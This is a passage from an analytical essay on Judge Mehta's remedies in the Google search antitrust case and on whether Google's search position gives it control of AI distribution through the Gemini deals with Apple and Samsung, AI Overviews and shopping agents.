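Raising a lot of capital is therefore not enough to fulfil Mehta's hope. Investors also need to believe that the AI company will earn more from each user than Google does. That is possible, since OpenAI sells subscriptions and does not depend on advertising alone. But investors could instead fund better models or more computing power, which Google cannot take away by bidding higher.

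The example also supports Mehta's concern about distributors. When both companies bid, the phone maker gets more than $12 million. If Google isn't allowed to bid, the phone maker gets $12 million at most, and probably much less if nobody else makes an offer.

Mihir Kshirsagar, writing in the University of Chicago's ProMarket, argues that very few companies could afford to compete in such an auction, naming Google, Microsoft, and possibly Meta and Amazon. Independent AI companies have heavy costs even before they pay for distribution. He puts the cost of training a leading model at between $100 million and $1 billion, and OpenAI's operating costs in 2024 at more than $5 billion. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power, and Anthropic on Amazon.

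Kshirsagar also thinks Mehta was wrong to treat AI as an outside force that would disrupt search. He sees it as a new format for search technology, one that Google helped to invent and is well placed to dominate. For example, publishers increasingly want AI companies to pay for their content, and Google can negotiate with them as their largest source of visitors, while a company like Perplexity can offer only money.

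Stoller was too pessimistic about whether chatbots could reach the public. He wrote that ChatGPT had more than 200 million weekly users, and OpenAI reported 900 million in February 2026, according to Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026). A company can evidently reach a mass audience without buying the default search placements that Google holds.

Kshirsagar also argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for tasks such as writing and coding, and go back to Google for quick facts. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* cites a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT received about 38 million prompts a day that resembled searches. Google received at least 14 billion searches a day, more than 350 times as many.

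Cristian Santesteban, an economist who has consulted for a client opposed to Google in search, argues that AI may make defaults more valuable. When a search engine answers a question directly, it can learn from follow-up questions and later purchases as well as from clicks. The company with the most defaults gets the most of this information, and Google can afford to bid up the price of defaults. He suggests capping payments for defaults if the court will not ban them.

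### Search since the ruling

Google's worldwide share of search has barely moved. StatCounter, which measures web traffic, put it at 91.05 percent in October 2026, according to Searchlab. MPGone's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026) uses StatCounter's data to calculate averages of 89.92 percent for 2025 and 90.42 percent for the first nine months of 2026.

Search market shares have changed more in the United States, where Mehta's order matters most. Search Engine Journal gives Google 84.13 percent there and Bing 10.52 percent. WebFX, a marketing agency, reports that Google's US share fell by more than three percentage points in a year. The remedies probably caused little of that drop, because Mehta's judgment was not due to take effect until early February 2026, 60 days after he entered it, and rivals would need time to build anything with Google's data.

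These percentages are also weak evidence about Mehta's forecast, because they compare search engines only with one another. If people switch from search engines to ChatGPT, Google's share of the remaining searches may stay the same. Google's revenue and the number of searches it handles are better evidence.

Google's search revenue and the number of searches have both grown. In the quarter when Mehta ruled, Google's revenue from "Search and other" was $56.6 billion, according to BestMediaInfo's *Alphabet posts first $100 billion quarter as ads and cloud lift revenue*. A year later it was $63.35 billion, up 12 percent, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Pichai said that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years and credited the company's investment in AI.

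Investors were less pleased. Revenue growth had slowed from the 17 percent that Pichai (2026) announced for the previous quarter in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. In *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, Huamani (2026) quotes fund manager David Wagner as saying that search growth needed to speed up because the market was worried about AI taking business from Google. One slower quarter is weak evidence that AI is taking business from Google, especially when people are searching more.

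So far, AI seems to have helped Google's search business more than it has hurt it, which fits Stoller's view that AI and search strengthen each other. This doesn't refute Mehta's forecast, which had no deadline. But in the meantime, while the default payments continue, Google keeps collecting the data and income that made it so hard to compete with.

A more direct test is whether anyone can outbid Google for the default on a major phone or browser. The deals Mehta listed in 2025 were more modest. OpenAI had partnerships with Apple, T-Mobile, Yahoo and others. Perplexity had persuaded Motorola to preinstall its app, but not on the home screen, and users could not open it by voice.

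Mehta said he was prepared to revisit a payment ban, or a milder measure, if the other remedies did not substantially restore competition. Tech Policy Press points out that it is unclear when he would do so or what would persuade him. Santesteban proposes that the court track what Google pays for defaults, whether independent rivals could afford to pay as much, and how many users switch search engines when a default changes. Because placement deals are limited to one year, Mehta could impose a ban without breaking any long contracts.

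## Whether Google's search position gives it control of AI distribution

In January 2026, a month after Mehta entered the final judgment, Stoller published *Will Google Become Our AI-Powered Central Planner?* on BIG. He argued that data and distribution will decide which AI model wins, and that Google's search monopoly gives it both. Google favours Gemini, its AI model and chatbot, across its own products and is placing it with retailers. It had also just agreed to supply the technology behind Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Stoller considered that agreement virtually identical to the one that made Google Safari's default search engine. He called Mehta's weak remedy "permission" to repeat the search scheme.

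Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia had the same worry, and he refused part of Google's request. Google wanted to license Google Maps or YouTube only to phone makers that also distributed Gemini. Its lawyers said that Gemini had no market power and that Microsoft did the same with its own assistant, Copilot. Mehta found no evidence for the claim about Microsoft and barred the practice. The ban applies even if Google leaves the condition out of its contracts and just turns away phone makers that refuse to distribute Gemini.

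The word "permission" is accurate in two respects. Google may pay other companies to place Gemini, within the limits on exclusive deals, and may promote Gemini as much as it likes on its own products.

### Google's own products

Google's results page is the clearest link between search and AI distribution. Asad Ramzanali and Joel Thayer, who filed a brief urging the D.C. Circuit to strengthen the remedies, report in ProMarket that by May 2026 more than 43 percent of Google searches returned an AI Overview, which users can turn into a ChatGPT-like conversation. Google owns the page, so rivals cannot bid for that space and none of Mehta's rules on contracts affect it. Google has also built Gemini into Gmail, Maps, Drive and Photos.

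AI Mode is the version of Google search that works like a chatbot. Roughly 75 percent of searches in AI Mode reportedly never send the user to another website, according to *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026), a press release from Stoller's employer, the American Economic Liberties Project. If people stay in AI Mode, Google keeps both the visit and the data.

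But the 43 percent figure measures how often people see Google's AI, whether or not they chose to use it. Someone who looks up a pharmacy's opening hours may get an AI Overview and then open ChatGPT to write a letter. The figure shows that Google can put a new AI product in front of an enormous audience at once, but not how many of those people then stop using other chatbots.

Search may also help Google get training data. Jing (2026), in *Google Isn’t Competing in AI on a Level Field*, argues that publishers depend on Google's crawler. In 2023 Google introduced a setting called Google-Extended, which was supposed to let a website refuse AI training and still appear in search. Jing argues that it gave publishers no real choice, so Google gets content cheaply in return for including them in search, while OpenAI, Anthropic and others have to compete for it on worse terms. Jing thinks those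 companies should sue. The argument supports what Stoller says about data and doesn't depend on Google's agreement with Apple.

### How the Apple deal differs from the search deal

In a joint statement on January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a "multi-year collaboration" under which Apple would base its next AI models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). They did not disclose the price, but Engadget's *Apple's Siri AI will be powered by Gemini* (2026) cites earlier reports that Apple would pay around $1 billion a year for a custom version of Gemini.

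Under a third agreement, Google started paying Samsung in January 2025 to preinstall the Gemini app on its phones, according to testimony that April from Peter Fitzgerald, a Google executive.

| | Google search in Safari | Gemini in Siri | Gemini on Samsung phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year | Apple pays Google a reported $1 billion or so a year | Google pays Samsung for each phone, plus a share of advertising revenue |
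| What the user sees | Google's results and advertisements | Siri, under Apple's name | Gemini, under its own name |
| Who runs the service | Google | Apple, on its devices and servers | Google |
| Room for rivals | Contract ruled out another default in Safari | Reportedly non-exclusive, and Siri can already use ChatGPT for some questions | Mehta's order lets Samsung install rivals |

The direction of payment matters because Google's search payments made it costly for Apple to switch to a rival or build its own search engine. Apple pays Google for Gemini, so it saves about $1 billion a year if it builds a good enough model itself, and a rival can win the contract by offering a better model or a lower price. *Apple-Google AI Deal Brings Competition Policy Questions Into Sharper Focus* (Kshirsagar, 2026) calls the search money a "non-compete payment" and the Gemini money a "service fee".

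Stoller's employer, which took up his argument in a brief to the D.C. Circuit in August 2026, responds by comparing the $1 billion with the $20 billion and concluding that Google is apparently subsidising Apple's use of Gemini. But Google was already paying Apple about $20 billion in 2022, before any Gemini deal. Showing a subsidy would require evidence that Google raised the search payment, or threatened to cut it, to get Gemini into Siri. Mehta's order forbids Google from making its search payments conditional on Apple choosing Gemini as a default.

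Google could also use its search profits to subsidize Gemini, selling it to Apple for less than it costs to provide. A smaller company could not match that price for long. Kshirsagar notes a Bloomberg report that Google won the contract partly on price. That is consistent with a subsidy, but it would also happen if several companies offered Apple good models and competed for its business. We can't tell which happened without knowing Google's costs.

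Kshirsagar sees the low price as a possible sign that AI models are becoming a commodity, with several suppliers offering much the same thing. If they are, that supports Stoller's view that distribution matters more than the model. But it also makes the Siri deal look better for Apple than for Google, because Apple controls the distribution and Google supplies the replaceable part. Kshirsagar also considers a more worrying explanation, that Apple could not build a competitive model. In that case, even one of the world's richest companies had to choose among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

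Madhavi Singh of Yale Law School makes the strongest case for the resemblance. In Bloomberg Government's *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech's Antitrust Catch-22* (2026), she points out that the search contracts also left users free to choose another search engine, but few did. It is unclear whether users will even be able to change the model inside Siri. She also fears that Apple, with Gemini available, will lose interest in developing its own model or finding another partner, as it did in search.

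Singh concedes that most people reach AI through separate apps or browsers and that Siri is not yet a major route to it. Safari, by contrast, was already one of the main ways Americans reached a search engine. An iPhone owner who prefers ChatGPT can ignore Siri and open the app. Her argument will be much stronger if people start asking their phones to do most things by voice.

### Apple users' data

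Stoller suggests that Google will gain data about Apple's users. It certainly does in search, but the Siri deal would add to that data only if Google could see what people ask Siri.

The companies' joint statement, however, said that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system, and would keep Apple's privacy standards. AppleInsider (2026) took this as confirmation that Google would get no Apple user data, but the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology published the view that the deal gives Google continued access to such data through Siri.

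AppleInsider's reading is more plausible, since a supplier does not usually see what happens on its customer's machines. But the companies never explicitly said that Google would receive nothing. They also mentioned Google's "cloud technology", and *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a Financial Times report that the deal is a cloud-computing contract, not a licence. Stoller would need evidence that some Siri requests reach Google's servers in a form Google can keep and use. Unless they do, the Siri deal brings Google money and prestige but not the information that made the search deal so valuable.

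### Whether the final judgment covers these deals

The order's effect on the Siri deal depends on how it defines a "Google GenAI Product." Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), an agreement that requires another company to use or license such a product must end within a year, and the Siri deal is supposed to last several years. The term covers Google's software and services, as well as its apps, that meet Mehta's test of answering general questions. The judgment's example is the Gemini app.

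Google could argue that people ask Siri their questions, and Siri is Apple's product. The plaintiffs could reply that the Gemini model is software Google offers to Apple, and that answering questions is one of its main functions. The only prohibition in the order that names Siri is about making a Google product the default there. Neither that prohibition nor the definition of a Google GenAI product addresses a model running unseen inside another company's assistant. Kershen, a Vanderbilt law student who wrote about the deal before its official announcement, thought the deal could well survive the remedies ruling, though its terms were unclear.

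The Samsung deal is much easier to classify because Google pays a phone maker to put a Google app in front of users, as it did with search. According to the testimony, Samsung received a fixed monthly payment for each device and a share of the app's advertising revenue, under a contract of at least two years. The amount did not become public, but a Justice Department lawyer called it enormous.

This deal would have given Stoller a better example than Siri of Google repeating its search strategy. Mehta's order still allows such deals, but Google cannot keep a two-year contract and has to pay for each placement separately. Samsung could therefore sell Google the button that opens an assistant and still sell Perplexity the assistant placement in its browser. Google can still outbid rivals for both, helped by its search income.

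### From distribution to prices

The "central planner" in Stoller's title refers to a further step, from deciding which AI people use to deciding what they pay. In January 2026, Google announced two shopping products. The Universal Commerce Protocol is a technical standard that lets an AI agent find a shop's products and buy them for a customer. Direct Offers lets advertisers offer a special discount in AI Mode to people who seem ready to buy.

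Stoller worries about the same agent acting for competing sellers, which he thinks resembles price-fixing. Suppose two shops sell the same running shoes for $100, and either would accept $80 to avoid losing a sale. If they set their discounts independently, each has a reason to undercut the other, and the price should fall towards $80. But if one company's software sets both discounts and can infer from a customer's past behaviour that he would pay $95, it can offer him the shoes for $95 from either shop. He then pays about what he would have paid if the shops had agreed not to compete, even though they have never spoken to each other.

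Google denied that its products would raise prices. It said that it prohibits merchants from showing higher prices on Google than on their own websites, and that Direct Offers can only lower a price or add a benefit such as free shipping.

This answers the simplest accusation, that Google will charge some people more than the listed price, but it doesn't fully answer Stoller. A shop could raise its listed price to $110 and then use discounts to keep the customers who would otherwise leave, so that everyone else pays more. A rule against charging more than the listed price also doesn't stop one system from coordinating rival shops' discounts.

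However, in the product Google described, merchants decide whether to offer a discount, while Stoller's scenario requires Google to decide the size of the discount. Most shoppers would also have to use Google's agent. OpenAI launched its own shopping protocol with the payments company Stripe in September 2025, so shops had another way to reach customers through AI. Stoller says he is describing a worst case. His scenario is a good reason to watch who sets the discounts, but it is not evidence that Google is fixing prices.

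### Distribution and model quality

Gemini's share of the consumer chatbot market rose from 7 percent in December 2024 to nearly 30 percent in the summer of 2026, according to the American Economic Liberties Project. Ramzanali and Thayer report that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in early August 2026 and that Google announced the same milestone for Gemini five days later.

OpenAI was still ahead that autumn. It reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that the Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users. The gap is probably wider than it looks, because a monthly count includes everyone who used the app even once that month, while a weekly count misses most people who use a product that rarely.

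Ramzanali and Thayer think Google's control of distribution explains much of how Gemini caught up. Their chronology suggests that distribution alone was not enough. Google already had most of its distribution in 2024, when it put AI Overviews at the top of its search results and Gemini was in many of its other products. But Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, Google's main competitor, declared a "code red" only at the end of November 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, which Ramzanali and Thayer call surprisingly capable. Once Google had a better model, its distribution probably helped the model spread faster than it could have from a start-up.

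Default placement matters much less when software developers pay for access to AI models through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. Developers can compare models directly, without a default set by a phone or browser. Ramzanali and Thayer cite one estimate that Google had 21 percent of API revenue in December 2025, while Anthropic and OpenAI together had 67 percent. If Google's advantage came mainly from having the best model, we would expect it to do better in this market.

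Quality and distribution are hard to separate completely, because search paid for much of Google's AI research. Google's Brain team was spending millions on computing by 2012, and Google bought the AI company DeepMind for $650 million in 2014. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Ramzanali and Thayer count all this as a benefit of the search monopoly. Search money gave Google an early lead in research but not control of what followed, because Google published the transformer openly and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

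Google also has a source of power that has little to do with defaults. It is one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers of computing, and OpenAI has started using its cloud service too. According to Stoller's employer, Anthropic has committed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud services and chips. Anthropic evidently expects to earn a great deal without Google's distribution. But Google will profit from that success, so it may gain whether people choose Gemini or Claude.

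None of this gives Google control of AI distribution by the end of 2026, but antitrust law may be slow to respond if Google gains it. Singh calls this a catch-22 because Section 2 requires proof of harm to competition. That proof is hard to find while several companies are doing well, and by the time the harm is obvious, it is hard to reverse. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) similarly warns that AI's opportunity to challenge Google in search may close if a payment ban comes too late.

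Stoller's employer, the American Economic Liberties Project, wants a ban on Google's payments for distribution that covers AI as well as search. Such a ban would stop Google from paying Samsung to install Gemini. It would not affect the Siri deal, in which Apple pays Google, or the AI Overviews on Google's results page. The group also asked the D.C. Circuit to order the sale of Chrome, which would remove one of Google's channels for Gemini, but the Justice Department has not appealed Mehta's refusal to do so.
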